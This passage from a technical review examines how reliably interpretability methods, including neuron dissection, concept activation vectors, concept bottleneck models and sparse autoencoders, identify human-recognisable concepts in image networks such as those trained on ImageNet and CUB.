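Newer work mostly tests how stable an explanation is within one probe dataset. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) redraw the probe images at random 100 times, name each unit after each draw, and report the set of names that covers at least 95 of the runs. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, names from Network Dissection varied less than those from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP in place of human labels. But redrawing keeps the share of horses roughly constant, so the invented horse-and-chair unit would get the same name nearly every time.

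They also derive how far a unit's measured match with a concept can be from its true value. For AUC on a scale from 0 to 1, with $n$ images, $m$ candidate concepts and a concept present in a share $\rho$ of images, the error is with probability $1-\delta$ at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}} .$$

With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the error limit for "dog" is 0.23 on ADE20k and 0.07 on Pascal. An error of 0.23 is nearly half the distance between chance and a perfect score. Pascal has half as many images but far more dogs, so the size of a probe dataset is a poor guide to its reliability for rare concepts. The formula assumes that all images come from the same source, so it doesn't cover a switch from one collection to another.

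Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, come closer to explaining the changes. They trained CAVs on an ImageNet ResNet50 for 148 of Broden's object concepts. For each concept, they collected 50 images that the CAV's classifier had wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse for "horse", and trained a second classifier with those images labelled as examples of the concept. None of the second classifier's training images showed the concept, yet the second classifiers recognised it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% by chance. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was 0.62.

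Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a CAV's accuracy comes from features that accompany a concept. Some of these features might be legitimate, since a cow mistaken for a horse does have similar legs and a similar coat. The two classifiers also used the same negative images, which probably makes their vectors more alike. Even so, if a "horse" vector depends partly on fences and fields, a probe dataset that shows horses in other settings will produce a different vector.

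*Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a CAV can also depend strongly on the choice of negative images, which is rather arbitrary. In one common version, the vector is the average activation of the concept images minus that of the negative images, so changing the negative images moves it even if the concept images stay the same. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that this version gave effects the right sign on the computer-drawn FunnyBirds, while the usual linear classifier produced noisy vectors and, in one network, a negative effect for wings that should have been positive. Averaging therefore helps with noise, but it can't correct an unrepresentative set of images.

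Two other studies vary the probe dataset. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed names for 32 of 64 units with the SUN2012 dataset, compared with 19 in earlier work with ADE20k. The two results come from different networks, so the dataset may not explain the difference. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses image models that can outline an object given its written name, and applies them to six datasets. These models could supply missing labels such as "ice rink", but any mistakes they make would become part of the explanation.

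### The same method on ImageNet and CUB

If explanations depend on the images used to produce them, a method's ranking on CUB may not hold on ImageNet. In the HIVE studies, BagNet's heat maps helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones better than GradCAM's did on CUB, but less well on ImageNet. On CUB, the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions was 18.0 points for BagNet and 5.2 for GradCAM. On ImageNet, it was 1.6 points for BagNet and 15.6 for GradCAM. The studies were small, so chance may explain part of this reversal. When people instead had to pick the right class for a correct prediction, GradCAM did better on both datasets.

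The cost of interpretability, meaning the accuracy a model gives up to use named concepts, also differs. The table shows how far two models without human labels, as tested by Srivastava and colleagues, fall below the original networks' accuracy. (The original network's accuracy on ImageNet comes from De Santis and colleagues.)

| Model and limit | Points lost on ImageNet | Points lost on CUB |
|---|---|---|
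| Label-free CBM, 5 concepts per class | 15.9 | 23.2 |
| Label-free CBM, average of 5 to 30 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| VLG-CBM, 5 concepts per class | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| VLG-CBM, average of 5 to 30 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

With five concepts per class, the label-free CBM loses more accuracy on CUB than on ImageNet, but the difference disappears with more concepts. This is possibly because CUB's classes are more alike. Five visible traits may not be enough to identify a species of sparrow, whereas a single phrase often nearly identifies an ImageNet class, as "groom" does for "bridegroom".

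Poor labels from CLIP are another possible reason, since CLIP-like models did only slightly better than chance on CUB's attributes in tests by Bader and colleagues. Random concepts beat the label-free CBM on CUB under the same limit, so five numbers are enough to separate most of these species. However, each random number can mix many traits, unlike a score that measures only whether a bird has a striped breast. VLG-CBM's small losses don't help decide between the two reasons, because its labels can reveal the class.

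The number of classes may matter less than how similar they are. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports that accuracy nearly levels off at 300 concepts on average across CUB and two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. It also reports that the number of concepts needed doesn't depend on the number of classes. These datasets have at most 200 classes, far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000.

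Researchers could use ImageNet to distinguish between these explanations, because it includes 120 dog breeds. They could build one label-free CBM for the breeds and another for 120 unrelated classes, using the same network, the same source of phrases and the same limit. If accuracy dropped much more for the breeds, and people checking a sample found CLIP's scores equally accurate in both groups, the similarity of the classes would be the likelier cause.

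## Can labels show that features found without supervision are concepts?

Labels can show that some features found without supervision are concepts, but only where someone has labelled the concept, and a good match with the labels isn't enough. Klotz and colleagues found on CUB that one kind of sparse autoencoder matched people's attribute labels better as its dictionary grew. But the matched features responded less when the researchers changed only the matching attribute in a picture.

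### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Unlike a CBM, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts, which is why M-CBM could use one to find its candidates. Its input is the activations $v$ that one layer of a trained network produces for an image, and the units in its dictionary are its latents. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, give the standard form. An encoder computes the latents $\phi(v)$, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

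$$\phi(v)=\sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\right),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v)+b .$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and $b$ is a learned offset. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents. Training minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total activation, which keeps most latents at zero. Other versions enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest latents for each image, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of images, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so that its first few latents already give a rough reconstruction.

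Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for "yellow", (0, 1) for "striped" and (0.6, 0.8) for "yellow and striped". To rebuild the activations (1.2, 1.6), the SAE can use the first two latents at 1.2 and 1.6, or the third alone at 2.0. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8 for the pair and 2.0 for the single latent. Training therefore favours one latent for properties that often occur together. On CUB, where the traits of a species nearly always occur together, training could favour latents for whole species.

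The training uses no words, so the latents have no names. A researcher can look at the images that activate a latent most and name it "striped belly", but the guess may be wrong, as with ProtoPNet's patches.

### Predicting ImageNet classes from single latents

ImageNet's classes are the most readily available labels. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP's activations for ImageNet's training images in *Beyond SAEs* and treated each of the 1,000 classes as a yes-or-no target. For each class, they used 50 training images to find the latent whose average activation differed most between that class and the others. They then ranked the validation images by that latent's activation and computed the average precision. A random ranking would score about 0.001, because only one image in 1,000 belongs to the class.

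The table gives results for dictionaries of 12,288 latents. Of the two less common methods, MP-SAE picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained, and iSAE is a version of TopK that allows negative activations. The last column shows how similar the directions of matched latents are when the same method is trained twice from different random starting points. A value of 1 means the directions are identical.

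| Autoencoder | Best single latent | Best five latents | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| BatchTopK | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| MP-SAE | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| iSAE | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Single latents predict ImageNet classes far better than chance, although the SAEs never saw a class label. The scores are nearly identical across runs even though the dictionaries differ. Two runs of a Matryoshka SAE can earn the same score with largely different latents, so a stable score doesn't mean that a particular latent would turn up again. However, the similarity between dictionaries is an average over all latents, and those that predict classes may be more stable than the rest. Choi and colleagues propose ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each image. It raises the similarity between runs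 to 0.78 but requires much more computation.

A more basic weakness of class targets is that they give higher scores to latents that behave like class labels. A latent that responded equally to every dog and to nothing else would detect dogs perfectly, but its average precision for any given breed would be about 0.008, because only 50 of the 6,000 validation images in ImageNet's dog classes show that breed. A latent for stripes on zebras, tigers and shirts would score badly for the same reason.

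In one example from *Beyond SAEs*, a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072 latents has one latent that responds to golden retrievers. A larger dictionary has six related latents, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. These are closer to the concepts a CBM would list, but each alone would probably predict "golden retriever" worse than the broad latent.

### Scoring how similar a latent's images are

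Pach and colleagues avoid labels altogether. Their monosemanticity score is high when the images that activate a latent resemble each other. A separate network, the outside encoder, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$. With the latent's activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and written $\tilde a_n$, the score is an average over pairs of images in which strongly activating pairs count most:

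$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

Suppose a latent has activations of 1.0 and 0.8 for two parrots, 0.5 for a ruler and 0 for a cup. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The three pairs without the cup have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a score of 0.81/1.7, or 0.48. If the latent ignored the ruler, the score would be 0.9. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give 0.14 with the ruler and 0.12 without it, so the purer latent would score lower, and the text's description as a weighted average is presumably right.)

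Latents from SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet images scored much higher than CLIP's own units. Even when an SAE had no more latents than CLIP had units, about 90% of its latents scored better. Pach and colleagues also asked 71 people on Mechanical Turk to compare the top 16 images of one latent or unit with those of another, in 1,000 questions. People chose the higher-scoring set 79.0% of the time overall, 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

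The participants judged which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing", so the study supports the score as a measure of similarity, but images of the same concept needn't look similar. Close-ups of koalas scored about 0.9, while stripes on a zebra, a shirt and a deckchair would probably score low, because the outside encoder compares whole pictures. The score therefore tends to favour latents for object classes over latents for attributes. In the widest dictionaries the best latents scored 1.00, which requires images with practically identical vectors. The highest scores deserve some suspicion, because a latent that responded only to near-copies of one photograph could score that high.

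The choice of outside encoder also affects the result. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, used three encoders to compute the average similarity between images from Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. Some encoders represent all images as vectors pointing in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images have high similarity. The monosemanticity scores followed the same order, with CLIP's the highest. A latent that responded to images at random would score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3.

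Scores from different encoders therefore cannot be compared directly, but this is less of a problem for comparisons that use a single encoder, as Pach and colleagues do with DINOv2 in their main experiments. Reporting how far a score exceeds the average similarity would also help.

Filus and Pokuciński instead compare images by the latents they share. If one image activates latents 1 to 4 and another activates latents 2 to 5, they share three of five latents, so their similarity is 0.6. This measure needs no outside encoder. Its correlation with the monosemanticity score exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings for DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. A latent can still score well because its images share context. In their example, a latent for bird wings scores well because beaks and feathers tend to appear in the same pictures. A latent for the whole bird would score well for the same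 reason.

### Matching groups of latents to attribute labels

Klotz and colleagues use human labels to evaluate four kinds of SAE, which they trained on CLIP and DINOv2 activations for CUB and for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Their method resembles Network Dissection but uses whole images instead of outlined regions. A latent counts as active in an image if its activation is above zero.

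They measure the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's images that have the attribute) and recall (the share of the attribute's images that activate the latent). One latent may cover only part of an attribute, such as striped bellies on sparrows but not on woodpeckers, so they match each attribute to a group of up to three latents. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. They choose each new latent by $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because other latents in the group can make up for its low recall.

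Here is an invented example with ten photographs, of which numbers 1 to 6 show a striped belly.

| Latent | Active in photographs | F1 | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 4, 5, 7 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| C | 1 to 9 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Matching a single latent by F1 would pick C, which is active in nearly everything. The group method works as follows.

1. A has the highest $F_{0.5}$, so it joins the group first.
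2. The method sets aside photographs 1 to 3, which A already covers, and looks for the latent that best matches the remaining striped bellies in 4, 5 and 6. B now scores 0.67 and C only 0.38, so B joins. The group's F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.83.
3. Only photograph 6 is left, and C is the one latent that covers it. Adding C would also bring in photographs 8 and 9 and lower the group's F1 to 0.80, so the method stops with A and B.

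Setting aside the covered images keeps the group from filling up with near-duplicate latents. When Klotz and colleagues took the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores, a Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents scored 0.08 on COCO, compared with 0.34 for the group method. (Both figures include the correction described next.) When they allowed up to 20 latents per attribute on CUB, half the attributes needed five or fewer. They suspect the SAE hasn't properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten.

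### Subtracting what an untrained autoencoder scores

A latent that is active in every photograph still has an F1 of 0.18 for an attribute present in a tenth of them. A larger dictionary also has more latents, so some will match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same matching on an SAE with random weights and subtract its score. If a trained SAE scored 0.40 with a small dictionary and 0.45 with a large one, while untrained ones scored 0.20 and 0.30, the larger dictionary would raise the raw score but lower the corrected score from 0.20 to 0.15. In their experiments, the untrained score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents.

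To check the measures, they also compared trained SAEs with untrained ones and with random activations. Their matching scores were clearly lower for the untrained and random versions. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, hardly changed, although it was designed to rate single latents rather than whole dictionaries.

After the correction, every kind of SAE still matched CUB's attributes much worse than linear probes trained directly on CLIP's activations. The activations therefore contain information about the attributes that the latents don't separate out. Errors in CUB's attribute labels limit both scores. The researchers looked at the four top images for "striped breast" and found that all four were at least partly striped, but one was plainly mislabeled.

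### Pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute

A latent can match an attribute label because it detects something that usually occurs with that attribute. For the COCO label "sports ball", the top four images of the best-matching latent in one SAE all relate to tennis, and one of them has no visible ball. To tell whether the latent detects tennis or balls, the researchers needed a picture of the same court without the ball.

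Klotz and colleagues made two sets of such pairs with Flux2, an image generator that can edit photographs. For synCUB, they gave it a CUB photograph and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and told it to change only that attribute and keep the bird, pose and background. For example, a solid breast might become spotted. The birds belong to the same 33 species as in SUB. For synCOCO, Flux2 removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene.

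| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | one attribute replaced | one kind of object removed |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |

People checked every synCOCO pair that was kept, but only the 54% of synCUB pairs on which a classifier disagreed with the intended labels. In a later blind check, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of the synCUB pairs the classifier had passed, so about one in ten of those pairs probably has a failed edit or some other unintended change.

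The perturbation score then measures whether the matched latents respond. For each pair, the group matched to the added attribute gets +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average over all pairs, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the removed attribute, and the score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

Suppose Flux2 turns solid breasts into striped ones in 100 bird photographs. The "striped breast" group switches on in 40 and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. The "solid breast" group switches off in 30 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.20, and the score is 0.55. A perfect score would be 2 here but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added, so the two datasets' scores aren't comparable. A group that is always active scores 0, however well it matches the labels.

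Because the groups are only on or off, the score misses changes in activation strength. A latent that fell from 5.0 to 0.1 when the stripes disappeared would count as unchanged.

### Larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs trained on CLIP's activations at six dictionary sizes, from 128 to 4,096 latents. The matching scores are corrected for the untrained baseline.

| Images | Autoencoder | Match with labels | Response to the edit |
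|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | TopK | rises up to 2,048 latents | peaks early, then falls sharply |
| CUB | BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | follows the match |
| CUB | Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | follows the match |
| CUB | JumpReLU | rises from 512 to 4,096 | roughly steady |
| COCO | TopK and BatchTopK | rises, then levels off | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| COCO | JumpReLU | levels off around 2,048 | falls only at 4,096 |
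| COCO | Matryoshka | rises, then levels off | rises up to 2,048, but stays lower than the others |

For TopK SAEs on CUB and three of the four kinds of SAE on COCO, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less well. The pattern was milder with DINOv2's activations, where Matryoshka SAEs on CUB responded best with the largest dictionaries. Across all settings, SAEs that matched the labels better also tended to respond better on synCUB, but the two scores were almost unrelated on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderate dictionary sizes and reporting both scores.

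They don't establish why the response gets worse. On CUB, part of the reason may be a lack of data, since the training half has about 6,000 photographs and the largest dictionary has 4,096 latents. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reconstruction of CUB's test photographs got worse as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. But on COCO, reconstruction kept improving while the response fell.

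Another possible reason is that a large dictionary has room for very narrow latents, such as one for each species. Suppose four species share a trait and an SAE has a perfect latent for each of them. If the labels are also perfect, one of these latents has an F1 of 0.40 for the trait, and a group of three has 0.86. For a trait shared by ten species, the figures are 0.18 and 0.46. Many of CUB's 312 attributes are rare, so three species latents can match some of these attributes well without responding to any particular trait. A researcher could test this explanation by checking how many of the matched latents in large dictionaries are active for only one species.

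### Which latents the scores reward

An invented set of four latents shows how differently the methods can treat the same dictionary.

| Latent responds to | Predicts a class | Similar images | Matches attribute labels | Responds to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One species | yes | yes | yes, for rare traits | no |
| Stripes on any object | no | no | partly | yes |
| Yellow anywhere on a bird | no | no | partly | yes |
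| A bird in flight | no | perhaps | no such label | not tested |

The perturbation test deals best with the species latent. A blue jay given a yellow crown is still a blue jay, so a latent for blue jays should stay on, and the group matched to "yellow crown" gets no credit. This works only if the network still treats the edited bird as a blue jay. Otherwise, latents for another species could switch on and get undeserved credit.

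The test doesn't show that a latent responds *only* to its attribute. In one SAE, three of the four top images for "orange upperparts" show birds that are orange underneath. The latents probably respond to orange anywhere, so they would switch on if Flux2 painted a brown back orange and would pass as detectors of orange upperparts. A stricter test would paint the belly orange and check that they stay off.

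Klotz and colleagues found that groups matched to unchanged attributes still switched on or off in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They consider these rates low, and random switching wouldn't raise the perturbation score because it averages out. But if one edit to a bird's breast flips about a fifth of the groups matched to other attributes, a user can't infer much from a single photograph. Some of the switching may come from redrawing the picture, from other unintended changes, or from latents that several attributes share, such as one for "yellow". Passing photographs through Flux2 without requesting a change would show how much comes from redrawing alone.

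The perturbation test can't assess the latent for birds in flight because it includes only latents that match a label. Such a latent doesn't directly lower the matching score, which averages over attributes rather than latents, but it doesn't raise the score either, even though any person would recognise the property. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched latents respond to low-level features or the background. CUB's labels can't distinguish those latents from ones that respond to real but unlisted properties of birds.

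ImageNet's class targets also still favor class detectors. Removing the dog from a picture would switch off both a latent for golden retrievers and a latent for fur. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the fur and keep the dog, or show the fur on another animal. Edits like these don't need a labelled dataset, so they could also be used to test latents that match no label. People could name a latent from the images that activate it most, a generator could add or remove what they named, and the latent's response would show whether the name was right.
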